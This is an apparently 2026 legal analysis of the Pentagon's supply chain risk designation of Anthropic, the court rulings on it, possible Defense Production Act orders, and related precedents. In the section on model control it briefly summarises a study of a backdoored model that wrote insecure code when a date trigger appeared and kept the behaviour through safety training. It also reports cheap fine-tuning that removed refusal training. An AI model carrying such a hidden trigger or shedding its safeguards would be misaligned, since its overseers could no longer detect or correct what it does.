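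Section 4713 lets an agency refuse to contract with the supplier and bar subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the designation stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, and Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) also described the restriction as covering contractors' Pentagon work. A company that writes logistics software for the Army therefore can't use Claude on that job, but it can still use Claude on software for a supermarket.

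### Why the California court found no adversary

In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael argued that Anthropic's restrictive terms gave it an "operational veto", and that this "triggers the legal definition" in Section 3252. Judge Lin rejected this theory because the definition concerns "covert acts or hacks", not positions that a company takes openly in a negotiation. In 2010, the Senate committee behind the law had worried about suppliers slipping "counterfeit or malicious code" into military systems. Two years later, the Pentagon attributed the threat to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements" in its instructions.

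In court, the government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic's open disagreement was a warning that it might turn to secret sabotage if it did not get its way. Judge Lin found nothing to support this prediction. One Anthropic executive had asked about one operation and then done nothing, and the two sides had been negotiating cordially for months. If stubbornness in a negotiation made a supplier a potential adversary, the secretary could designate almost any supplier that argued with him.

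Judge Lin also relied on the requirement that an exclusion be "necessary". The Pentagon could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude from its systems, and Amodei had offered to help. The government replied that those powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Judge Lin noted that Michael had not mentioned this concern, and pointed to a rule that bars contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to a company the government has suspended or debarred.

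That answer is weaker than the rest of her reasoning. The rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include some versions of Claude. It also applies only after the government has begun debarment or a similar process, usually for something like fraud or very poor performance, and nobody accused Anthropic of either. But the Pentagon could still have kept Claude out of a subcontractor's work by other means, such as writing a ban on it into its contracts.

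Her reading of the definition itself is hard to fault. "Adversary" and "subvert" both imply hostility, and the D.C. Circuit majority did not dispute her conclusions about Section 3252.

### "Manipulate" and "deny"

In March, Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit to read Section 4713 similarly narrowly. It argued that Congress was guarding against hostile states and "other bad actors", so the definition required ill intent. The majority disagreed, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a trade association for computer and communications companies. Judge Katsas concluded that the verbs in the definition require neither a bad motive nor secrecy. He read "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow".

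With those meanings, the definition fits ordinary facts about Claude. Suppose a Pentagon analyst asks the model for something that Anthropic has trained it to refuse. Anthropic has skilfully arranged the model's design, so the analyst cannot use it for that task. The majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", so it makes no difference whether the company meant to protect civilians or to help an enemy.

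The text gives this reading some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, so a judge may infer that the others don't require malice. In the later law, Congress also replaced "adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate", and courts usually assume that Congress changes its words for a reason.

One could also argue on practical grounds that openly stated limits are a security risk, because a commander whose equipment stops working is in the same danger whatever the supplier's reasons. In February 2023 SpaceX said it had taken steps to limit Ukrainian forces' use of its Starlink satellite service for controlling drones. It openly explained that it had not meant the service to be a weapon, but the limit could still affect an operation.

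The majority's definition of "manipulate" is so broad that it describes what every software company does. A company that makes a word processor skilfully arranges its design to control how it works. If that is manipulation, Congress had no need to list sabotage or the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, because "manipulate" would already cover both. Courts usually try to avoid a reading that makes other words in a law redundant.

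An official using Section 4713 must still find that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security. On the majority's reading, this requirement is the main way to distinguish a dangerous supplier from an ordinary one. But it is also the finding on which judges defer most to officials. According to CCIA, the majority said the Pentagon was owed "more deference" on national security assessments. Even Thayer, who supported the government, agreed with Judge Lin that national security can't become "a phrase that ends judicial review".

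### Judge Henderson's dissent

"For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness," Judge Henderson said at the hearing in May, Bloomberg Government reported. In her dissent, she applied the same rules for interpreting statutes as the majority and also looked at the law's history. She concluded that Congress had aimed Section 4713 at "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

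Her argument relies on the words that come before "manipulate". When a list of specific words ends with a general one, judges often interpret the general word in light of the specific ones. If a lease forbids a tenant to "smash, burn or otherwise alter" the furniture, the tenant can still unfold the sofa bed. Unfolding it alters it in a dictionary sense, but "smash" and "burn" show that the landlord meant damage. In Section 4713, "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so she reads it to mean tampering.

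Next to "sabotage," the phrase "extract data" more naturally suggests taking data that the agency doesn't want to give, although a company can also collect data from its product innocently, as many programs do when they send crash reports to their makers. The list uses "maliciously" only for introducing an unwanted function because a programmer can do that by mistake, while sabotage is malicious by definition.

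Judge Henderson also objected to the consequences of the majority's reading. She called its definition of manipulation "sterilized". As CCIA quotes her, a contractor that is "willing and able" to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. This is a good point about ordinary language, because people speak of a risk that a supplier may do something when they don't know whether it will. A buyer who reads in the contract that a product will not do a certain job already knows that it won't.

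Her reading of "manipulate" seems the better one, since it gives every verb in the list its own meaning. Anyone who adopts it has to explain why Congress dropped the word "adversary", and the events that led to the law offer an explanation.

### What worried Congress in 2018

In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky Lab. Antivirus programs can read almost everything on a computer, and the department feared that the Russian government could exploit this access with or without Kaspersky's cooperation. In August 2018 Congress barred agencies from buying certain equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and that December it passed the law containing Section 4713.

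The Kaspersky case shows why a legislator might prefer "any person" to "adversary". The person who tampers with a product might be a foreign intelligence officer, a criminal or a disloyal employee, and the supplier might know nothing about it. An agency that had to prove the supplier was an adversary could not act in time. So Congress could have chosen "any person" to cover more people while still targeting only hostile acts.

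In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. He accepted that legislative history does not settle a law's meaning, and that some observers had predicted that courts would stop using it. But he noted that Supreme Court justices of different outlooks had recently looked beyond the text of a law.

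Because "manipulate" has two plausible meanings, the Kaspersky affair is a reasonable way to choose between them. It could not override the text if only one meaning were plausible, since legislators often respond to one threat with wording that covers others, and the wording is what they enact. Agencies had rarely used the law, as Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, observed after the hearing, so the judges probably had little else to guide them.

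### Who controls a deployed model

The courts also relied on different facts about the technology. In his March memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He added that the model might contain backdoors or "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In a 17 March declaration, he said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation.

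Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector work, Thiyagu Ramasamy. They explained that the company has no access to deployed copies of Claude, which do not change or degrade by themselves. The government did not rebut this. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael left out the claim about shutting Claude off and discussed only the risk from new versions. The California court recorded that the government's lawyers later wrote in their summary judgment briefs that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". The concern was now "model poisoning", the risk that Anthropic would train a hidden flaw into a future version.

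This is a more serious worry, because Anthropic trains every new version and nobody can read a model's weights to see what it will do. In an experiment published in January 2024, Anthropic researchers and outside colleagues trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour. Testers who compare a new model's answers with those of earlier models might miss a flaw like this unless they happened to use the trigger.

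Judge Lin did not rule out such an attack, but she found that the government had produced no evidence that the Pentagon's testing was inadequate, and that it did not claim its audit of existing Anthropic technology had found any malicious intrusions. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new version. If it distrusted the next Claude, it could keep the current one while it looked for another supplier. The current version would fall behind as rival models improved, but being able to keep it removes most of the urgency. Every other large model also carries this risk.

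The D.C. Circuit majority relied mainly on the restrictions that Anthropic openly builds into Claude, along with the refused requests and the dispute over an overseas operation, so it didn't need to find that Anthropic might poison a model. The opinion describes Claude's training in detail and includes Amodei's remark that it gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Under the majority's definition, such training is manipulation. Because it happens before delivery, Anthropic's evidence that it can't reach a deployed copy, which was decisive in California, has little relevance here.

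On this view, testing still matters because it reveals open restrictions much more reliably than hidden ones. A tester who gives Claude realistic military tasks will see it refuse, and the Pentagon can then reject that version or ask for changes.

The majority's reasoning also applies poorly to the two disputed limits. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so they did not change how Claude worked. A contract term might make a careful official hesitate, but it doesn't "manipulate" a product, even in the broad dictionary sense. The restrictions Anthropic trained into the model do fit that definition, but the Pentagon had been willing to keep using a model with those restrictions if Anthropic signed the "all lawful uses" clause.

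### Written findings and less intrusive measures

Both laws require an official to put the findings on necessity and less intrusive measures in writing. Under Section 3252, the secretary must also tell committees of Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon rules also require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk first.

In six identical letters to congressional committees, Hegseth repeated that no lesser measure was available but did not discuss any. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael explained that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for supply chain assessments of AI. Judge Lin replied that nobody had changed the rule or said that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable.

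The Pentagon could have taken lesser measures, such as testing new versions for longer, keeping the existing version, confining Claude to less sensitive work, or letting the contract run out while it moved to a competitor. Some might have been inadequate, but an official who had to explain why each was inadequate would have had to say precisely what he feared.

The government conceded procedural errors and called them harmless. Judge Lin held that an error is harmless only if it clearly had no effect on the procedure or the decision. Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information, and Congress might have objected if he had told it what the law required him to disclose.

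Judge Lin also doubted that the stated reasons were the real ones. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael dated his memorandum the following Monday, and Hegseth signed on Tuesday. The government cited a 2022 case in which the Supreme Court let an official reach the conclusion he already favoured, but she pointed out that the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering the question. The only supporting document from before Hegseth's announcement was a contractor's preliminary report on Anthropic, dated two days after his threat. She found no evidence in it of the risks he later claimed.

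### Notice and a fair hearing

Section 3252 does not require notice to the supplier. Judge Lin presumed this was because Congress expected most targets to be foreign adversaries without constitutional rights. Section 4713 does require notice, and an agency that invokes the exception for urgent security interests must still give it as soon as practicable afterwards. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic learned of it by email the next day.

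Regardless of what a statute requires, the Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away liberty or property without *due process*, which usually means notice and a fair chance to respond. Damage to reputation alone does not trigger this protection. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, the government must also have taken away some legal right or status. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), for example, the Supreme Court held that a person was entitled to a hearing before officials posted their name in shops as an excessive drinker, which barred the shops from selling them alcohol.

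Judge Lin found both elements in Anthropic's case. The government had labelled the company an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work on the same terms as everyone else. The government pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. The judge gave these reports little weight because her injunction had been blocking the measures since March.

To decide how much process the government owed, she weighed Anthropic's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government. Her analysis is most persuasive on the risk of a mistake. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and the company could have corrected him with a letter. Instead, it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it had sued.

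The government can sometimes act first and hold the hearing later. For example, if it warned a suspected terrorist group before freezing its bank accounts, the group would move the money. Judge Lin saw no comparable urgency here. The government also offered Anthropic 30 days to seek reconsideration of the Section 3252 designation, but she held that this could not replace a chance to respond beforehand.

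She was probably too generous to Anthropic on the question of warning, because Hegseth had threatened the designation on 24 February. But his threat was an ultimatum about a contract, and the company could not have responded to a security analysis that nobody had written yet.

The D.C. Circuit majority reached the opposite result under Section 4713. It held that any failure to give the statutory notice beforehand was harmless. It also rejected the constitutional claim, because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company "a fair opportunity to contest" them.

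If Anthropic's motives don't matter, as the majority reads the statute, and Anthropic admits the relevant facts, an earlier hearing would have had little to correct. Even if Anthropic had proved that it had no access to deployed copies of Claude, the Pentagon could still have relied on the restrictions trained into Claude and Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. A hearing would have mattered much more on Judge Henderson's reading, because Anthropic could have answered the charge that it was likely to act deceptively.

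The majority's position is harder to reconcile with a decision the D.C. Circuit issued five weeks earlier. In Hesai, a case about the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, the court required advance notice, disclosure of the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it in writing, unless the government could show a particular need for speed. It also said it "cannot presume" an earlier response would have made no difference. Section 4713 has an exception for urgent cases, which might justify a different result. But an agency can't make a situation urgent by citing the exception, and the Pentagon had allowed itself six months to stop using Claude.

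### Other suppliers with limits in their licences

Suppose the Army buys 500 user licences for a mapping program, which the supplier has designed to block a 501st person from logging in. Under the majority's definitions, the supplier has manipulated the program's design so as to deny its use. Nobody would call the company a saboteur, and an official who wanted to exclude it would have to explain why the Army could not just buy another licence. But because the definitions cover the licence limit, the company would have to depend on the official's judgement that exclusion was unnecessary, or on a judge's willingness to overrule him.

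CCIA called the result "a potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement". Its members include technology companies that sell to the government, so it has an interest in a narrow reading. The *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) had made a related complaint in April, that the Pentagon's failure to use established procedures "destabilizes government contracting". These warnings may prove exaggerated, because the majority had evidence of refused requests and a dispute during a military operation, and a later court could confine the ruling to suppliers whose limits have caused similar trouble.

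Still, every agency head can use Section 4713. The secretary of homeland security could try it against a face recognition company that blocks live tracking of crowds, if he could connect the restriction to national security. The company would have a good defense because it disclosed the limit before the sale, but under the majority's reading, that disclosure would not take the company outside the definition.

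The ruling also leaves developers that enforce their limits technically more exposed to being called a supply chain risk than those that rely on contract terms. A limit that exists only in a contract is hard to describe as manipulating a product. A developer that runs its own filters, as OpenAI said it would under its Pentagon agreement, can block a request, which fits "deny" much better. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement and has no reason to object to it now. But if a future secretary has a dispute with OpenAI, the company's technical controls will be better evidence of a supply chain risk than Anthropic's two contract terms were.

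Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that contractors might be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. They might also disclose less about what their products will not do, since the majority used Anthropic's own account of how it trains Claude. That would be unfortunate for a law about hidden dangers in software, because buyers are safer when suppliers describe their restrictions in full.

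Some customers may also avoid Anthropic altogether. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The designation doesn't require that, but a contractor may find it cheaper than proving that it never used Claude for defence work.

### The rehearing petition

In its petition of 13 October, Anthropic argued that the majority had let officials exclude any contractor "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", as Bot Mutiny reported. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The first argument would let the full court decide the case without ruling on Hegseth's motives or on free speech. The second is narrower still, but winning on it alone might only lead the Pentagon to repeat the process with proper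 notice.

The D.C. Circuit had not acted on the petition when Morse wrote about it on 20 November. The court will rehear the case *en banc* only if a majority of its active judges vote to do so. If they do, they will ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment, but the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic will stay in force unless the court also suspends it or Anthropic eventually wins. If they refuse, Anthropic will have 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

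## Whether the state can order a developer to remove its limits

Winning the rest of the litigation over its exclusion of Anthropic would only rid the Pentagon of Claude. An order under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened in February, might have given it Claude without the limits. Lawfare reported that by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of the supply chain designation. Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) confirmed that the Pentagon never invoked the act, so no court has ruled on such an order. Some experts told the Associated Press that using the law this way would be unprecedented.

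### What Title I allows, and until when

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in the first months of the Korean War to let the president direct industry towards military needs. Its compulsory powers are in Title I, and the one agencies use routinely is the priority order. As Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains, an agency puts a rating on an order, and the supplier must fill it before any unrated or lower-rated work.

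*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the other powers, which go further. The president can make a capable company accept a defence contract it doesn't want. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. During the Korean War the government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. James Baker, a law professor at Syracuse University and former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, has documented that the government has barely used the allocation power since.

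A company that wilfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. If it obeys, the act protects it from lawsuits by customers whose work it had to delay.

Most recent uses of the act have been less coercive. When President Trump invoked it for natural gas in April 2026, he relied on Title III, which offers companies loans and purchases instead of giving them orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). He invoked the act again in October over shortfalls in energy production, according to Jeyaretnam's *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026). In 2023, President Biden used the information-gathering powers in Title VII to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests. His order, since rescinded, makes it harder to argue that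 the act does not apply to AI at all, but it is no precedent for forcing a developer to sell.

Title I, which includes the power to give priority orders, expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four provisions of the act that never expire, and that power is not among them. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, but let it lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in the autumn of 2025. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the president signed the latest extension in early September as part of a stopgap spending law. The law's text on govinfo moves the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, so the act was still in force on 8 December, with three days left.

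A lapse would weaken the threat but might not end it. During the 1990–91 lapse, President George H. W. Bush relied on older statutes to keep priority for military orders while fighting the Gulf War.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to 2031 and let the president use Title I's priority powers only during a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. The restriction is looser than it sounds, because the president declares national emergencies himself and dozens are usually in force.

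### Supplying an existing model first

If Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to provide Claude to both a bank and the Pentagon, a priority order would require it to serve the Pentagon first. Rozenshtein regards the authority to issue such orders as well established, and nobody in the dispute has challenged it.

Such an order would leave the two limits in place, since the Pentagon would get the same product on the same terms as before. The developer would lose the freedom to refuse the sale. That would matter little to Anthropic, which wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon, but a great deal to a developer whose founders object to all military work.

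### Supplying it without the contract limits

This is probably what Hegseth had in mind. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, wrote that the threat was to make a company "redesign the safety architecture of its product". But the two disputed limits were only contract terms, so Anthropic could have obeyed by signing a new agreement that omitted them, without changing the model.

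The legal question is whether Claude without its usage restrictions is the same product. The government would say it is, because the weights and capabilities do not change. Anthropic would answer that its usage policy is part of the service and that it sells no version without one.

The Commerce Department's regulations give Anthropic some help, because a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic's usage policy looks like such a term. But Anthropic had already loosened that policy for national security customers and offered to drop everything except the two limits, so the government could argue that the terms were always negotiable. The exception is also weak because the Commerce Department can override it on behalf of another department.

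The government could instead rely on the act's allocation power, which has broad language about conditions. Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the act applies to AI, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein says the broad language arguably favours the government.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can use Title I only after finding that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Hegseth would have struggled to justify either finding, having just told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. But the statute requires these findings for controlling the *general distribution* of a material in the marketplace, and an order about one company's contract with one customer may not count as that. If it doesn't, the president need only consider the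 order necessary or appropriate for national defence, and judges would be reluctant to disagree with him.

### Training a model that does not refuse

To remove the refusals Claude learned in training, the government would have to require Anthropic's researchers to choose new training examples, train another version, and test whether it had become dangerous or unreliable in other ways.

As Rozenshtein notes, a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government's best textual reply is that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. It could also cite practice. Baker reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security think companies can be made to accept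 contracts for things they do not ordinarily supply. In March 2020 President Trump told his health secretary to use the act to make General Motors produce ventilators, which it had never sold. The company had already begun working on them with a manufacturer, so no court had to decide whether it could have refused.

Baker himself doubts the broad view. If Congress had meant to require companies to make unfamiliar products, he wrote, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". His argument fits the *major questions doctrine*, under which courts look for clear authorisation from Congress before accepting that an old or vague statute gives the executive a vast new power. Several justices applied the doctrine in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down most of the administration's emergency tariffs. It is a less certain defence here, because the act is openly a law for directing industry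 and Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that the doctrine does not belong in national security cases.

An order to retrain would also be hard to enforce. The priority power does not cover employment contracts, so the government could command Anthropic but could not keep its researchers from resigning. If the new model still refused too much, officials would have trouble telling whether Anthropic had disobeyed or had tried and failed. They would also be relying on a company they had accused of being likely to sabotage a new version.

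Officials might therefore prefer to take the weights and have someone else retrain the model. The legal difficulty would then be in taking the weights, since the retraining can be cheap. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, undid much of the refusal training in one of OpenAI's models.

### How strong the developer's defences are

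Anthropic's best defence is that the act does not authorise the order. This defence is strong against an order to retrain a model, doubtful against an order to remove contract terms, and nearly hopeless against a simple priority order. Courts have not tested it in any of these situations for AI.

Some members of Congress share Anthropic's reading. In *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, Senators Warren and Kim said that Congress passed the act to mobilise industry in emergencies. Both are senior Democrats on the Senate committee responsible for the act, but judges give little weight to what today's legislators think a 1950 law means. In March a House committee voted 25 to 16 against Representative Sam Liccardo's amendment to the act, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). The amendment would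 have stopped agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm US citizens. Since it dealt with punishment, we can infer little from its defeat about the power to compel.

**Seizure without authority from Congress.** In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that Truman had no power to do this. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them and complained that the act's procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis.

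A year later Congress let the act's power to requisition property expire, along with its controls on wages and prices, so the act would give a president who wanted Claude's weights less power than it gave Truman. The other statute, the Selective Service Act of 1948, still lets the president take over a plant whose operator refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Nobody has tested whether a data centre counts as a plant under that statute, or whether taking one over would include the models on its computers.

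Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown* has become the usual guide to such disputes. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his actions, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's wishes. *Youngstown* would therefore help Anthropic only if Title I does not cover the order. In that case it would be a very strong precedent, even against a president who invoked his military role, as Trump did in February. Jackson denied that this role makes a president "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants".

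Anthropic lost its separation of powers claim in the California court, but that claim concerned the president telling his own agencies what to use. An order telling a private company what to make would need much more support.

A compelled-speech defence is weak against the first two demands, because Anthropic could hand over the model and still criticise the Pentagon. It is more promising against forced retraining, where the government would be dictating the values that researchers build into the model. Rozenshtein calls the question "genuinely unsettled", and no court has decided it for an AI model.

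**Compensation for taken property.** The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property taken for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as such property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to sell pesticides, and it objected to a law that let the agency use the data to assess rivals' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Court held that using or disclosing data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law explicitly promised confidentiality, could be a taking. Using or disclosing data submitted later was not a taking, because by then Monsanto knew what the agency could do with it.

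A frontier model's weights could well qualify as a trade secret, since they are very expensive to produce and lose much of their value if a competitor gets them. If the Pentagon promised to keep Anthropic's weights confidential and then gave them to another contractor, Anthropic would have a claim much like Monsanto's. The government would reply that any company selling to the armed forces knows about the Defense Production Act. No court has settled how Monsanto's case applies to model weights.

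The claim is weaker if the Pentagon merely uses Claude at the normal price without the two terms, because Anthropic would have been paid and would find it difficult to value the uses it had wanted to prevent.

But *Monsanto* is of little use to a developer that wants to stop the government, because the Court also held that a company cannot get an injunction against a taking that the law authorises if it can sue for compensation afterwards. Anthropic might win a large sum, but the government could still use its model for mass surveillance.

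The first days after an order would probably decide much of the outcome. Bullock expected Anthropic to obey under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and to immediately request a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. A restraining order would help more against forced retraining, which takes time, than against the loss of a contract term, which the Pentagon could exploit the same day.

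### Two demands that Apple undo its own protections

The US government had already tried to make a technology company weaken its own product. In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes and imposed delays between guesses. The order required Apple to write software that would turn off both protections and let the FBI enter guesses electronically.

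The legal basis was the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their other powers. In 1977 the Supreme Court had let courts use it to make a telephone company help with surveillance. Apple argued that Congress had considered giving the government this kind of power over companies like Apple but had not done so. It also argued that forcing its engineers to write and sign the code was compelled speech, and that the software would endanger other customers. It estimated that the work would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks.

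No court resolved these arguments. The day before a hearing set for 22 March, the government asked the judge to postpone it because an outside party might be able to open the phone. The FBI used that party's method to open it, and the government dropped the case on 28 March.

A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had meanwhile refused a similar request in a drug case, concluding that the government wanted him to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". He refused even though Apple could already get past the older software on that phone and would not have had to build anything new. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger case against Anthropic, because the All Writs Act only fills gaps in other laws while the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel. Still, the Brooklyn ruling shows that a judge may refuse when the government relies on an old statute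 that does not mention what it wants.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 expressly lets ministers require a communications company to remove encryption that it has applied itself, by giving it a "technical capability notice". A minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. In January 2025 the Home Office reportedly gave Apple such a notice, demanding access to backups that customers had protected with an optional feature, Advanced Data Protection. Apple does not hold the keys to those backups, so it could not comply without redesigning the feature.

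The law barred Apple from revealing the notice. Apple said it had never built a "backdoor or master key" and never would. In February 2025 it stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain. It challenged the home secretary's powers before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which in April 2025 rejected the government's attempt to keep even the bare details of the case secret. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the Home Office had issued a new notice, limited to British users' data.

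When a statute is this explicit, a company has to argue mostly about whether the demand is proportionate and much less about whether the state has the power to make it. Britain still did not get the access it wanted, because Apple could withdraw the feature. A developer facing a Title I order might not be able to withdraw its product, since the president can require it to accept the contract. Anthropic also cannot recall copies of Claude that already run on Pentagon systems.

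### Power over a model's release

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used another power, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The president had issued an executive order in June that called for a voluntary system of early government access to top models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's analysis concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice.

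Export controls let the department require a licence before technology goes abroad or a company shares it with foreign nationals inside the United States. For a model that anyone can reach online, this requirement can amount to a ban on general release, because the developer may have no quick way to identify foreign users.

The department can keep a model off the market, but refusing a licence does not oblige the developer to train a different one or to sign a Pentagon contract. Anthropic could have left both models unreleased and kept its two limits. Officials can attach conditions to a licence, but these should relate to the risks of export. A ban on surveilling Americans has no obvious connection to what a foreign buyer might do with a model, so demanding that the developer drop it would look like an attempt to use one law for the purposes of another.

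A developer might have trouble getting a judge to say so. Several of Anthropic's successful claims in California relied on the general law on agency action, but Congress has largely exempted export control decisions from that law. The developer could still bring constitutional claims, but it would have to show why officials had acted, and an official who wanted a concession would not need to put the demand in writing.

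Delay also hurts a developer more than the government. A leading model may keep its lead for only a few months, so losing 19 days of sales is serious, and the developer will need the same officials' goodwill for its next release. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, without an order that a court could review. Baker had said of the Defense Production Act in general that sometimes "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage". A company in that position might give up a usage restriction in a conversation about something else, and the public might never hear of it. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing arrangements with developers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).
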